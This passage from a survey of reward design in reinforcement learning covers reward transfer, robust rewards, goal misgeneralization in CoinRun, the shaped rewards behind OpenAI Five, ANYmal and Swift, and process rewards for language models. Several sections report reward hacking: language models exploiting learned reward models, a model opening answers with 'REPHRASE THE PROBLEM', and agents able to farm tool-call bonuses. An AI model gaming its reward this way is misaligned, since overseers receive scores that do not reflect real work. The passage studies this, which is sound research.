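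The method was tested by learning a reward in one environment and training a new policy on it in another. In small random tasks with 16 states, a reward that depended only on the state led to optimal behaviour under new transition probabilities. A reward that also depended on the action led to behaviour little better than random.

In a simulated maze, the expert went around the left side of a wall. Fu and colleagues then changed the maze so that the only route was on the right. Only agents trained on the state-only version of their reward reached the goal consistently. Most of the other rewards encouraged the agent to follow the old route, which was now blocked.

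In the hardest test, the expert was a simulated four-legged robot that ran forward, and the new robot's two front legs were shrunken and disabled. Agents trained on the state-only reward learned to turn around and crawl with their hind legs, averaging a score of 130 over five runs. Copying the original policy scored −59 and training on the true reward scored 316, so the learned reward transferred only part of what the designer wanted.

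Restricting the reward to states can also hurt performance when the environment stays the same. On a simulated running task called Half-Cheetah, agents trained with the state-only reward scored 892, compared with 1,840 when the reward could depend on actions. A state-only reward can't directly favor some actions over others, such as those that use less energy.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for a wide range of assumptions about how an expert chooses actions, a reward learned from demonstrations under one transition rule isn't guaranteed to have the right optimal policies under another. The same problem arises when the new agent uses a different discount factor. Fu and colleagues avoid the problem for changed transition rules by assuming that the true reward depends only on the state.

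A designer can also collect demonstrations in more than one environment. If an expert in the corridor switches commands after the rewiring, a reward for one command cannot explain both demonstrations. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that experts in two sufficiently different environments can be enough for a reward to transfer to any transition rule. With one expert, the paper guarantees transfer only to small changes in that rule, and only under further conditions.

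*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm for choosing those environments. It first requests demonstrations in each available environment, then concentrates on the environments where more demonstrations would best clarify the uncertain parts of the reward. It learned equally transferable rewards from as few as a fifth as many demonstrations as the methods it was compared with. It still requires experts willing to repeat the task and environments that designers can change, such as a laboratory where they can vary an object's weight or friction.

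### When the reward may be wrong

A reward can also be wrong before anything in the environment changes. Reward-robust reinforcement learning assumes that the true reward is somewhere near the one that the designer wrote. The designer defines a set U of plausible rewards, and the algorithm looks for the policy with the highest return under the worst reward in the set:

max over π of [min over r in U of J(π, r)]

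Here J(π, r) is the expected return of policy π under reward r. One way to solve the problem is to train the policy against an adversary that searches for a worse reward. A larger set of rewards protects against more mistakes but usually makes the policy more cautious.

Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*, noticed that such sets usually contain many rewards that differ only by a potential-based term and so rank all policies in the same order. An adversary working from noisy estimates can waste updates moving between these rewards instead of finding one that makes the policy perform worse.

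They illustrate this with a task in which an agent chooses between two actions that lead to the same next state. The rewards, r₁ and r₂, can each be anything from 0 to 1. Because both actions connect the same two states, potential-based shaping adds the same amount to both rewards. The pairs (0.9, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.1) therefore represent the same preference, because only the difference r₁ − r₂ matters for the choice, and it is 0.5 in both.

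Liu and colleagues replace each family of equivalent rewards with one representative. They could set the second reward to 0, which turns both pairs into (0.5, 0), or centre the rewards on 0, which gives (0.25, −0.25). Either way, the adversary searches along a line from −1 to 1 instead of over a square.

In this example, the choice of representative also changes which policy looks most robust, because the worst case depends on the size of the return as well as the ranking of policies. In the original square, the worst rewards are (0, 0), so every policy has a worst-case return of 0. If the second reward is always 0, choosing the first action has a worst case of −1 and choosing the second has a worst case of 0. If the rewards are centred, either action alone has a worst case of −0.5, and only an even mixture achieves 0.

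Liu and colleagues proved that their replacement preserves every policy's worst-case return if the potential is 0 in the starting state, so equivalent rewards then give exactly the same return. The two-action example omits the later rewards that would have to cancel any amount added to the first one. Liu and colleagues' practical algorithm adds a penalty to its training objective to push the starting state's potential toward 0.

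For larger tasks, Liu and colleagues avoid training an explicit adversary. They rely on earlier work showing that adding a bonus for random choices, or a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, solves the max-min problem for certain sets of rewards. They train a network to estimate the potential-based part of the environment's reward, subtract that part, and run PPO with the bonus or penalty on what remains.

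They compared this method with the same form of robust PPO without the subtraction, using five training runs per task. These results use the original reward, without deliberate errors:

| Task | Random-choice bonus, without → with subtraction | Reference-policy penalty, without → with subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,905 → 3,215 | 2,882 → 3,249 |
| Walker2d | 2,862 → 3,386 | 2,677 → 3,577 |
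| HalfCheetah | 1,387 → 1,626 | 1,583 → 3,288 |
| Humanoid | 463 → 506 | 373 → 418 |
| Seaquest | 604 → 832 | 616 → 840 |
| Adroit Pen | 4,240 → 5,085 | 4,434 → 6,087 |

The method also scored higher on the other two tasks, Reacher and Pong. Across all eight, the improvements ranged from 9% to 108%.

Liu and colleagues then trained walking and running agents on altered rewards that sometimes favoured moving backwards, and tested them on the original reward. On Walker2d, with the largest errors they used, the subtraction raised the average return from −260 to −188. But both methods had scored above 2,800 without the errors, so neither was robust to errors of this size.

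They also restored the subtracted part a quarter at a time. The return fell at each stage, from −188 to −197, −207, −252 and −260. Using a random potential instead of the learned one gave an average of −226, with much more variation between runs. These tests support their claim that the particular part they removed had been interfering with training.

The results are further evidence that two rewards with the same best policy can train agents of very different quality. They don't show that designers should avoid potential-based hints, because the part that Liu and colleagues removed was already in the environment's reward and nobody had chosen it to guide the agent. The method also can't correct for something that all the plausible rewards leave out. If none of them includes passenger comfort, for example, comfort won't affect even the worst case.

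### A correct reward and the wrong goal

An agent can learn the wrong goal even when the reward is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent avoids obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The agent earned a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else, so shaping could not have misled it. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers later moved the coin, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end.

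The agent still avoids obstacles competently in the new levels, but it behaves as if it had a different goal, a failure called goal misgeneralization. Unlike in reward hacking, the agent earns a low reward there, so the failure could be detected with the same reward function.

In every training level, approaching the coin also meant approaching the right-hand end, so a potential based on distance to the coin would have given the same hints as one based on distance to the end. Because the agent had no experience that could distinguish the two goals, changing the reward terms would not have settled which one it should learn. Similarly, one set of demonstrations can't always identify an expert's reward.

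In another experiment, the agent collected keys and used them to open chests, earning reward only for opening chests. There were twice as many chests as keys during training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When Langosco and colleagues reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it didn't need, even though it had never received a bonus for collecting them. Langosco and colleagues suggest that collecting keys was easier to learn as a goal because the agent encountered keys more often than it earned rewards.

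Changing the training levels helped more. When just 2% of CoinRun's training levels had the coin in a random place, agents were much more likely to pursue it in new levels, and further variation strengthened this effect. Varying only the obstacles had not been enough, because the coin stayed in the same place.

A designer may not know which feature needs to vary. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies regret-based training methods, which look for levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. Levels that distinguish the intended goal from a substitute may be too rare to affect the average return much, but an agent pursuing the substitute will do badly in them. In grid-world experiments, agents trained on randomly varied levels still learned the wrong goal. Agents trained with the regret-based methods did so less often, though these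 methods did not always find the levels needed to prevent it.

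## Why do robots and game-playing agents still train on hand-shaped rewards?

The main practical argument for hand-shaped rewards is that agents trained on them have hiked up a mountain, beaten champion drone pilots and won at a complex video game. Engineers still write such rewards for walking robots in 2026. Three older systems make good test cases because their designers published both the reward terms and the results.

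### Three successes and their rewards

Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe OpenAI Five, which played a video game in which two teams of five characters, called heroes, try to destroy each other's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, or roughly 20,000 decisions per hero, so a reward for winning alone would be very sparse. The designers wrote a table of 21 rewards and penalties, including these:

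| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 |
| Destroying a barracks, an important enemy building | 6 |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 |
| Gaining 100 gold | 0.6 |
| Dying | −1 |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 |
| Each second on the wrong route across the map | −0.15 |

Killing an enemy carries a penalty, but the kill also brings gold and experience, which earn their own rewards, so the penalty only reduces the total. A barracks is worth more than a win only early in the game, because the designers multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes of play. After 40 minutes, a barracks is worth about 0.78. The designers describe their reward as loosely modelled on potential-based shaping, without its guarantee.

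In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the Dota 2 world champions, Team OG, by two games to none. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, although its opponents abandoned 3,140 of the games it won. It played with 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and it used hand-written rules to buy items and choose which abilities to improve.

Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, trained a four-legged robot called ANYmal with a reward of 11 terms. Three of these, each with a weight of 0.75, pay the robot for moving at the commanded speed, turning at the commanded rate and not drifting sideways. The other eight are penalties:

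- bouncing or tilting the body
- lifting a foot unnecessarily high
- hitting something with a knee or shank
- moving the joints fast or jerkily
- bending a knee too far
- changing the joint targets abruptly
- using high torque
- letting a foot slip

The weight on torque is only a millionth, but it multiplies the sum of the squared torques in 12 joints, so the weights alone don't show which terms matter most.

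The robot completed a 2.2-kilometre hike on a Swiss mountain, with 120 metres of climbing, in 78 minutes, compared with the 76 minutes a hiking planner suggests for people. It never fell, and stopped only for its handlers to fix a detached shoe and change batteries.

*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes how a drone called Swift was trained to fly through gates. Its reward has four parts: progress toward the next gate, keeping that gate in the camera's view, smooth commands, and a penalty of 5 for crashing. Progress is the distance to the gate before a step minus the distance after it. Like the humanoid terms that Jeon and colleagues tested, this is a difference of potentials without γ. Before discounting, a drone that closes a ten-metre gap receives the same progress reward whether it takes one second or two.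 A faster drone receives more in total because it passes more gates in a training run of fixed length.

Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions and set the fastest time by half a second. Its reward had no term for winning, and it had no information about its opponent. Of its ten losses, four came from hitting the other drone, four from hitting a gate and two from flying too slowly. The researchers note that Swift may take too much risk when ahead and too little when behind. It therefore probably lost some races because its reward differed from the task metric, but it still reached champion level.

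### What else produced these results

Each team combined its reward with other methods, and only an ablation, an experiment that removes one component, can separate their effects. Berner and colleagues ablated the shaped reward by training a smaller version of OpenAI Five on wins and losses alone. It reached a skill rating of 155. A scripted program that can defeat beginners has a rating of about 105, and a ten-point lead means winning about 85% of games. The agent could therefore learn to play competently without a shaped reward, but it needed far more experience than an agent trained with one.

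The version that beat Team OG was rated 254, but the 99-point difference doesn't measure the value of shaping, because that version trained for ten months on much more hardware. The experiment also changed more than the reward, since the designers lengthened the agent's planning horizon from three minutes to an hour so that a distant win would still count.

For robots, much of the difficulty is moving a policy from a simulator to a real machine. A common remedy is domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's properties at random so that the policy can't rely on any one version of them. *ECHO* (2026), a controller for humanoid robots, varies torso mass by up to 10% and ankle friction by up to 50%.

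Swift's designers tested how much this kind of realism mattered and found that a progress reward alone was not enough to produce a champion. The earlier method that supplied the progress reward completed the track in an idealised simulator, but could not finish a lap once the simulator included realistic aerodynamics or sensor errors. A version trained with domain randomisation also failed. For Swift, the designers flew their drone for about 50 seconds, measured how its sensing and motion differed from the simulation, and continued training with those differences included. Swift then finished in every condition. Given the same data on sensor errors, the other methods got further round the track but still did not finish reliably.

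Miki and colleagues used the reward only to train a "teacher" policy that had perfect information about the simulated terrain. The policy that controlled the real ANYmal on its mountain hike was a "student" that learned to copy the teacher's actions while receiving noisy and incomplete maps. Its ability to cope with snow or tall grass, which make the sensors unreliable, came largely from this second stage. The designers also gave the robot a basic stepping cycle that the policy only had to adjust, so it didn't have to learn to step from the reward.

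Miki and colleagues also used a curriculum, a planned increase in difficulty during training. The terrain became harder, and five of the eight penalties started small and grew. *Versatile Loco-Manipulation through Flexible Interlimb Coordination* (2025) likewise starts such penalties at zero and raises them over the first 10,000 training steps to speed up learning. Knox and colleagues suggested the same approach for crash penalties in driving.

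### Rewards in 2025 and 2026

Many current controllers are still trained on long lists of reward terms. *Attention-Based Map Encoding for Learning Generalized Legged Locomotion* (2025) uses 14 for a newer ANYmal and 16 for a humanoid. After training its first controller, the team added a penalty for moving the joints while standing, because the robot needed it to stand well in the real world. *ECHO* uses 17 terms and gives the largest weight to how long the feet stay in the air.

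These weights don't transfer easily between robots. *Multi-Loco* (2025) trains four kinds of robot with a shared method, but the weight for following the commanded speed is 6 for the four-legged robot, 4 for a two-legged robot on wheels and 2 for the humanoid. In *MPC-Injection* (2026), the weights for a four-legged robot trained on a fully shaped reward include 0.014 for angular momentum and 0.045 for abrupt changes in action. Such exact values suggest a lot of tuning.

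Robots trained on hand-shaped rewards can perform well. In *World-Model-Augmented Visual Locomotion for Humanoids on Foothold-Constrained Terrain* (2026), a humanoid crossed stepping stones, stairs, gaps and narrow beams in 37 of 40 real-world trials. Its reward includes standard hand-written walking terms, but the paper attributes much of the performance to a learned model that helps the policy anticipate what comes next.

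*Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* uses a reward with fewer than ten terms. They cover following commands, the height and direction of the feet, the robot's default pose, staying up, keeping the torso upright and acting smoothly. The reward is still hand-shaped, because the terms for the feet and pose describe how to walk. The choice of algorithm also mattered. When the simulator pushed the robot every one to three seconds, PPO struggled, while two algorithms that reuse past experience learned to walk within 15 minutes on one graphics card.

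Recorded or prepared movements can replace some reward terms. According to *OmniRetarget* (2025), reward engineering is "often the main difficulty in humanoid RL", partly because earlier teams added terms to compensate for errors in the human movements that their robots copied. *OmniRetarget* produces cleaner movements and then needs only five reward terms, which shifts some of the designer's work from the reward to the data. *Agile perceptive multi-skill locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2026) also trains basic skills from movement datasets before the robot learns harder courses. Its robot crossed stairs, gaps and fallen branches, and briefly reached six metres per second while jumping down from obstacles.

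When researchers remove reward terms one at a time, they often find that a term defined part of the task. In *RuN* (2025), a humanoid trained without the task reward imitated human motion better but failed the task. One trained without the reward for matching joint positions lost its human-like posture.

*Safe Physical Human-Robot Rolling Technique on Realistic Human Models using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a clearer example, in which a simulated robot learns to roll an injured person over. The researchers retrained the robot with one reward term removed at a time and ran each resulting policy 100 times on each of five body models. Without the penalty for force, the robot earned more of the remaining reward but pushed far harder. Without the penalty for jerky motion, the safety figures were similar, but the robot completed fewer rolls and could change its force suddenly enough to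 injure a patient.

### Constraints in place of penalties

A penalty lets an agent break a limit whenever doing so earns enough reward elsewhere, so the designer has to search for the right weight. *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (2023) describes one such search. A simulated robot trained only to move forward with little torque showed three faults, and the engineers added terms to correct them. They raised the weight on body contact, which reached 10,000, and raised the weight on slipping because the feet still slid. They later lowered the slipping weight and then raised the weight on gait. With a constraint, an engineer can directly specify how much slipping is acceptable.

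*LoComposition* (Kordos, Franz et al., 2026) applies this idea to the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. The reward has terms for following commands and a penalty for mechanical power, but none for walking style. Constraints limit torque, joint speed, tilt and similar quantities. When the robot exceeds a limit, the algorithm calculates a number δ that grows with the size of the violation. It multiplies the reward for that step by 1 − δ and reduces the weight on later rewards. If δ is 0.2, the robot loses a fifth of the reward it would have received. This deters violations only while the robot expects positive rewards, because shrinking negative rewards would benefit it.

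Most versions were trained 12 times in simulation. In the table, energy is the work done by the joints divided by the robot's weight and the distance travelled. The last column gives the share of steps on which the robot broke the limit it broke most often.

| Training method | Terrain level reached | Energy | Steps over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional reward with many terms | 3.0 | 0.64 | 13.3% |
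| Constraints and power penalty | 3.11 | 0.28 | 0.5% |
| Same, with limits as penalties | 3.01 | 0.34 | 1.9% |
| Same, with no limits | 2.5 | 1.53 | 53.4% |
| Same, with no power penalty | 3.72 | 1.18 | 0.86% |
| Same, with added constraints on gait | 2.65 | 0.43 | 0.9% |

Compared with the conventional reward, the new method used 56% less energy and broke limits 96% less often. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because its training objective directly includes the energy use and limits being scored. The team argues that efficiency and safe operation are requirements of the task, which is reasonable for a robot that runs on a battery. The last row shows that rules about how long the feet should stay in the air, and how many should touch the ground, made the robot less efficient and worse on rough terrain.

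The comparison between constraints and penalties is less conclusive. Kordos and colleagues used a single weight for all the penalties and tried values of 0.1, 10 and 50. Only 10 produced a stable trot, and they trained the version with that weight three times. Tuning each penalty separately might narrow the gap, but constraints are meant to avoid that tuning.

The team tested its method on the real robot with and without the power penalty. On the hardest course, with two platforms and a ramp, the robot succeeded four times out of five with the penalty and never without it, even though the version without it had reached harder terrain in simulation. That version bounded with all four feet off the ground about a quarter of the time, which probably made it more sensitive to small timing errors. The team did not test the conventional reward on the real robot, so the 56% and 96% figures apply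 only to simulation.

Constraints still leave the designer with choices. Kordos and colleagues had to set the limits and the weight on power, which they raised gradually during training. But they found these choices easier to transfer. To train two other four-legged robots in simulation, they changed only the limits and scaled the power weight with the robot's mass.

### Rewarding the result of a race

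*Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio, 2025) tested whether racing drones need a progress reward like Swift's. Its alternative gives a drone 10 points for passing a gate while in the lead, 5 for passing one while behind, and 50 for finishing a lap first, with penalties for crashing and for sharp turning commands. The gate rewards are still a kind of hint, but a drone receives them much less often than a progress reward.

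They first trained drones to fly alone on two tracks. Without obstacles, drones trained on the progress reward succeeded in 100% of simulated runs on one track and 98% on the other, and drones trained on the sparser reward took 11% to 13% longer per lap. With obstacles, drones trained on the progress reward never completed a run on either track. Those trained on the sparser reward succeeded in 98% of runs on the easier track but none on the harder one.

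Pasumarti and colleagues argue that the progress reward discouraged drones from moving away from a gate, which they had to do to get round an obstacle. That can't be the whole explanation, because a drone that moves two metres away loses two units of progress and regains them on the way back. Apart from discounting and lost time, the detour doesn't reduce the total reward, and it earns more than crashing. The drones more likely failed to discover the detour, especially since they had to learn where the obstacles were from their own position.

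Racing two drones against each other during training made the sparser reward much more effective. The resulting policy won 91% of its simulated races on average, including races on both obstacle tracks. It also transferred to real drones better than the progress-trained policy did. Its average speed differed from simulation by 0.43 metres per second, compared with 0.76 for the progress-trained policy, and it crashed less often.

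Each pair of methods met in only three real races. On the real track without obstacles, the new policy did no better overall than the progress-trained one, because it crashed in all three races against an erratic opponent. The experiment shows that a robot can learn agile flight without a reward at every step. But much of the improvement came from competition, and tasks such as climbing stairs have no natural opponent.

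### From success to adequacy

The success of these systems doesn't show how often hand-shaped rewards work. If a robot learns to hop in place and its team gives up, the team probably won't publish the reward. Even successful teams usually publish only their final reward weights. Knox and colleagues found that autonomous driving teams tuned their rewards by trial and error, but the finished rewards don't show how many versions the teams discarded.

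OpenAI Five is a partial exception. Berner and colleagues wrote most of its reward at the start of the project, from their knowledge of the game, and made only minor changes afterwards. This is good evidence that people who know a task well can sometimes write a useful reward without much tuning. They also had an unusually clear test of success, since they could play the agent against people and count its wins.

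Successful robots also provide less evidence about hints than their long rewards suggest, because some of the reward terms are part of the task. ANYmal's penalties for knee collisions and high torque, for example, protect the machine and save energy. Its penalty for lifting a foot too high is closer to a hint about how to walk. The mountain hike shows that engineers can write a good objective with many parts by hand. To show that the hints helped, they would have to retrain the robot without them while keeping the penalties that express real requirements.

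Researchers usually report training time, but figures on the human work of designing rewards are scarce. Swift's main training run took 50 minutes and the recent humanoid's took 15. If a designer needs 20 attempts to get a reward right, training alone takes about 17 hours for Swift and five for the humanoid, not counting the time spent watching the robot and deciding what to change. Fast simulators have made trial and error much faster, which helps explain why engineers still rely on it. Trial and error would be much less practical on a physical robot that needed weeks of practice for each attempt.

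## Does training language models call for shaped rewards?

A roboticist who wants a robot to walk well has to write a reward for walking, but a company that trains a language model on mathematics can check the final answer. The resulting reward is correct but gives no guidance on how to reach the answer. It is also very sparse, because an answer can run to thousands of words and receive a single score. Researchers disagree about whether to add feedback on intermediate steps.

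### One score for thousands of words

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the question plus the text so far, and each action adds a token. When the answer ends, a program checks the result or a reward model scores it. Every earlier token earns zero reward.

The training algorithm then has to divide the credit among the tokens. A common method called GRPO has the model write a group of answers to the same question and compares their rewards:

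advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of 16 answers are correct and earn 1, while the rest earn 0. Each correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage. Training therefore reinforces any mistakes that the model corrected within a correct answer, and discourages the sound steps in a wrong one. These errors tend to average out, but only over many answers.

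If all 16 answers fail, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the group. This happens about 7% of the time when each answer has a 15% chance of being correct, and about 85% of the time when each has a 1% chance.

An outcome reward scores only the finished answer. A process reward also scores intermediate steps, such as a line of algebra or a database search, and often comes from a learned model.

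### The case for rewarding only the answer

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is the best-known argument for outcome rewards. It describes R1-Zero, a model trained with two equally weighted rewards. The accuracy reward came from comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution or running a program against test cases. The format reward encouraged the model to put its reasoning between designated tags, but neither reward judged the reasoning itself.

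During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model also began to check its own work and try other approaches, although the reward had no term for either behavior. The team had avoided human examples of reasoning at this stage because it suspected they would keep the model from finding better methods.

The team had also tried process reward models, and gives three reasons for abandoning them:

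- It is hard to define what counts as one step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and people can't label enough steps by hand.
- A model trained against a learned reward finds ways to exploit it, and retraining the reward model takes more computing power and complicates the process.

The third reason applies to any learned reward, including one that scores only final answers, so it supports exact checks more than it counts against feedback on steps. *DeepSeek-R1* also cautions that its failed attempts don't prove process rewards can't work.

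R1-Zero's success depended on what the model could do before this training. It could already solve some competition problems, so some of its answers earned a reward from the start. The same approach did not meaningfully improve the AIME results of two much smaller models. The method also used a lot of experience. R1-Zero wrote about 5.3 million answers, with 512 for each of 10,400 updates.

When DeepSeek trained the final R1 model, it added a reward term equal to the share of words in the intended language, because R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese. The term slightly lowered test performance, but the team kept it because people found the reasoning easier to read. Like the force penalty on the robot that rolls patients, this term expresses something the designers wanted for its own sake.

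### Rewarding progress

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, make the case for feedback on steps. They argue that a process reward should measure how much a step changes the chance of reaching the right answer, and not whether the step looks correct. To estimate that chance, they have a second model, the prover, finish the solution many times from the same point. The progress of step a from state s is

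A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where V(s) is the prover's success rate before the step and Q(s, a) is its success rate afterwards.

Suppose one step lowers the success rate from 0.60 to 0.55 and another, in a different attempt, raises it from 0.30 to 0.50. If the reward equals the success rate after the step, the harmful step gets a higher reward (0.55) than the helpful one (0.50). The progress reward is the change in success rate, so the harmful step gets −0.05 and the helpful one gets +0.20.

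During training, each step's credit is the trained model's chance of success after the step plus α times the prover's progress, where the constant α sets how much progress counts. If the prover were the same as the trained model, the progress term would only rescale the update that the outcome reward already provides. A prover that is too weak fails after any step and one that is too strong always succeeds, so the progress of either doesn't distinguish good steps from bad ones.

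One way to make a stronger prover is to give the original model K attempts and count a success if any is right. If a step raises the chance of success in one attempt from 0.1 to 0.2, its progress is 0.10 with K = 1, about 0.25 with K = 4 and only 0.03 with K = 32. When Setlur and colleagues used progress scores to search for solutions, a prover with K = 4 worked better than one with K = 2 or K = 32.

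They then trained two Gemma models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. Adding progress rewards to a learned outcome reward raised accuracy by more than 6% over the outcome reward alone, whereas earlier automated process rewards had improved results by only 1% to 2%. It also reached the same accuracy five to six times as fast, measured in training iterations. That measure excludes the work of training the separate network that supplied the progress rewards, for which the researchers had to sample complete solutions from the prover and then many more continuations from points within them.

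Rewarding the prover's success rate after each step, instead of the change in that rate, led the trained model to begin its answers with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM" and often get them wrong. Restating a problem does nothing to solve it, but a capable prover still has a high success rate afterwards, so the step received a high reward. Under the progress reward, it would have received about zero.

### Where progress departs from a potential

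The progress reward has the same form as potential-based shaping without discounting, with the prover's success rate as the potential. Over a whole answer, the progress rewards add up to the final success rate minus the initial one. The final rate is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so it equals the outcome reward. The initial rate is constant for each question, so adding the progress rewards to the outcome reward leaves the best policies unchanged.

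But Setlur and colleagues' algorithm credits each step only with its own progress, not with the progress of later steps. If it included later progress, the sum would be the outcome minus the prover's success rate before the step, which on average provides no information beyond the outcome reward. Leaving out later progress gives the model new information but loses the guarantee.

For example, suppose a model's success rate would be 0.9 if it continued a solution with algebra and 0.7 if it continued with a diagram. The prover is worse at algebra, so its success rate falls from 0.5 to 0.3 after the algebraic step and rises from 0.5 to 0.8 after the diagram. With α = 1, algebra gets a credit of 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 and the diagram gets 0.7 + 0.3 = 1.0, so training favours the worse choice. The researchers' analysis requires that the prover and the trained model not differ too much in which steps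 raise their success rates.

### Dividing one score among the words

*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that avoids the extra computation of a prover by using attention weights that the reward model already produces. A typical reward model assigns one of these weights to each token as it calculates its score, and the weights add up to 1. The method divides the final score among the tokens in proportion to these weights. If a three-token answer scores 8 and the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the tokens receive 4, 2.4 and 1.6.

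They compared this with giving the whole score at the end and with dividing it equally. The table shows the average score the reward model assigned during training.

| Task | Score at the end | Equal shares | Shares by attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Replies to users | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

On the film reviews, the attention method needed fewer than half the training steps to match the ordinary method's best score. On the summaries, the difference was within the margin of error. For the replies, dividing the score equally among the tokens gave most of the improvement, although equal shares don't indicate which words mattered. When the researchers required longer film reviews, training with a single final score often became unstable, but training with the score divided either way did not. Much of the benefit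 therefore seems to come from having some reward at every token.

Chan and colleagues also present a proof that their method is potential-based and so can't change the best policy. Their potential is the final score multiplied by the attention weights of the tokens so far. But the theorem requires a potential fixed by the current state, and both the score and the weights depend on tokens the model hasn't written yet.

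This matters because the learning algorithm credits a token only with rewards from that point on. Suppose a model is choosing between two words to end an answer. One leads to a score of 1 and receives half the attention, so it earns 0.5. The other leads to a score of 2 but receives a tenth of the attention, so it earns 0.2. If the model trains only on the divided score, it will learn to choose the word that gives the worse answer. Behboudian and colleagues found a similar mistake in potentials that depend on the action. The method allows part of the reward to be kept at the end, which reduces the risk.

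### A different meaning of "shaping"

In work on human feedback, "reward shaping" often means transforming the reward model's score rather than adding an extra reward to guide learning. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) use the term this way in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*. They aim to stop a language model from pursuing very high scores, which often reflect errors in the reward model rather than better answers.

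Their method subtracts the score of a reference answer, written by the model as it was before this training, and passes the difference through a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1:

reward = 1 / (1 + e^−(score − reference score))

An answer that scores the same as the reference gets a reward of 0.5. Scoring 2 points higher raises the reward to 0.88, and scoring 5 points higher raises it to 0.993, after which further gains add almost nothing. The reward is also the reward model's estimate of the probability that a person would prefer the new answer to the reference.

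This transformation keeps individual answers in the same order, but it can change which policy is best. A policy that always scores 2 points above the reference averages less than one that scores 10 above half the time and 2 below otherwise. After the transformation, the steady policy averages 0.88 and the erratic one 0.56. Potential-based shaping is meant to prevent such changes, but here the designers want the change because they don't trust the original reward.

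Fu, Zhao and colleagues trained a small Gemma model with PPO and had another language model compare its answers with those from before training. After one pass through the data, and with a correction for answer length, the model trained on raw scores won 0.1% of the comparisons and the one trained on transformed scores won 70.8%. Rescaling the scores by their running minimum and maximum did nearly as well, at 67.0%. Clipping them to a band around their running average gave 0%, so limiting the reward isn't enough by itself.

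These figures compare models at the end of training, after the one trained on raw scores had collapsed. If the researchers had compared the best version of each model from any point in training, the transformation would have made little difference. It mainly gives engineers more time to stop training before the model deteriorates. It also helped less with GRPO, which has no value network for extreme rewards to disrupt.

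### Agents that use tools

The argument for process rewards is stronger when a language model acts as an agent, for example by searching a database and changing a customer's booking over dozens of turns. If such an agent fails every attempt in a group, it learns nothing from an outcome reward. *SpeechGym* (2026), a training environment for voice agents, therefore adds 0.1 for each successful use of a tool and subtracts 0.1 for each failed one. Four failed attempts that would all have earned 0 might now earn 0.30, −0.10, 0.20 and 0.10, so the agent can learn from the differences. However, an agent could in principle collect the bonus repeatedly by making needless calls.

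Learned process rewards are harder to build for agents than for mathematics. According to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), labelling each step by hand costs too much, and reward models trained for one kind of task often fail on others.

Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, tested hand-written step rewards on simulated airline customer service. Their first version gave 1 for exactly the right action, 0.3 for looking something up and 0.1 for other changes to the database. They later measured how often each kind of action occurred in successful and failed attempts. Lookups were equally common in both, so they cut that reward to 0, and they changed the reward for other database changes to −0.1. These are the results for their 30-billion-parameter model:

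| Training | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 58.0% |
| Outcome reward, ordinary GRPO | 54.0% |
| Outcome reward, GRPO adapted for many turns | 68.0% |
| First step rewards, same adapted GRPO | 54.0% |
| Recalibrated step rewards, further changes to GRPO | 69.5% |

The first step rewards did harm partly because of how they combined with the outcome. In a failed attempt, a lookup gained about 0.05 from its own reward and lost about 0.87 from the outcome, so training discouraged lookups the agent needed.

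The 14-point drop overstates the harm from the step rewards, because the learning rate also differed. Modecrua and colleagues attribute 70% of the gap to that difference, which leaves about four points for everything else. The final advantage over outcome rewards is only 1.5 points, or three of the 200 simulated conversations in the test. The experiment shows that plausible step rewards can do harm, but it doesn't show that good ones beat a plain outcome reward.

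*Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) reports a clearer benefit for agents that analyse data. Its agent trained with a learned process reward scored 78.7% on one benchmark and 64.8% on another, outscoring an agent trained on outcomes alone. The outcome-only agent stopped improving after about 200 training steps, as its choices became less varied, while the process-reward agent kept improving.

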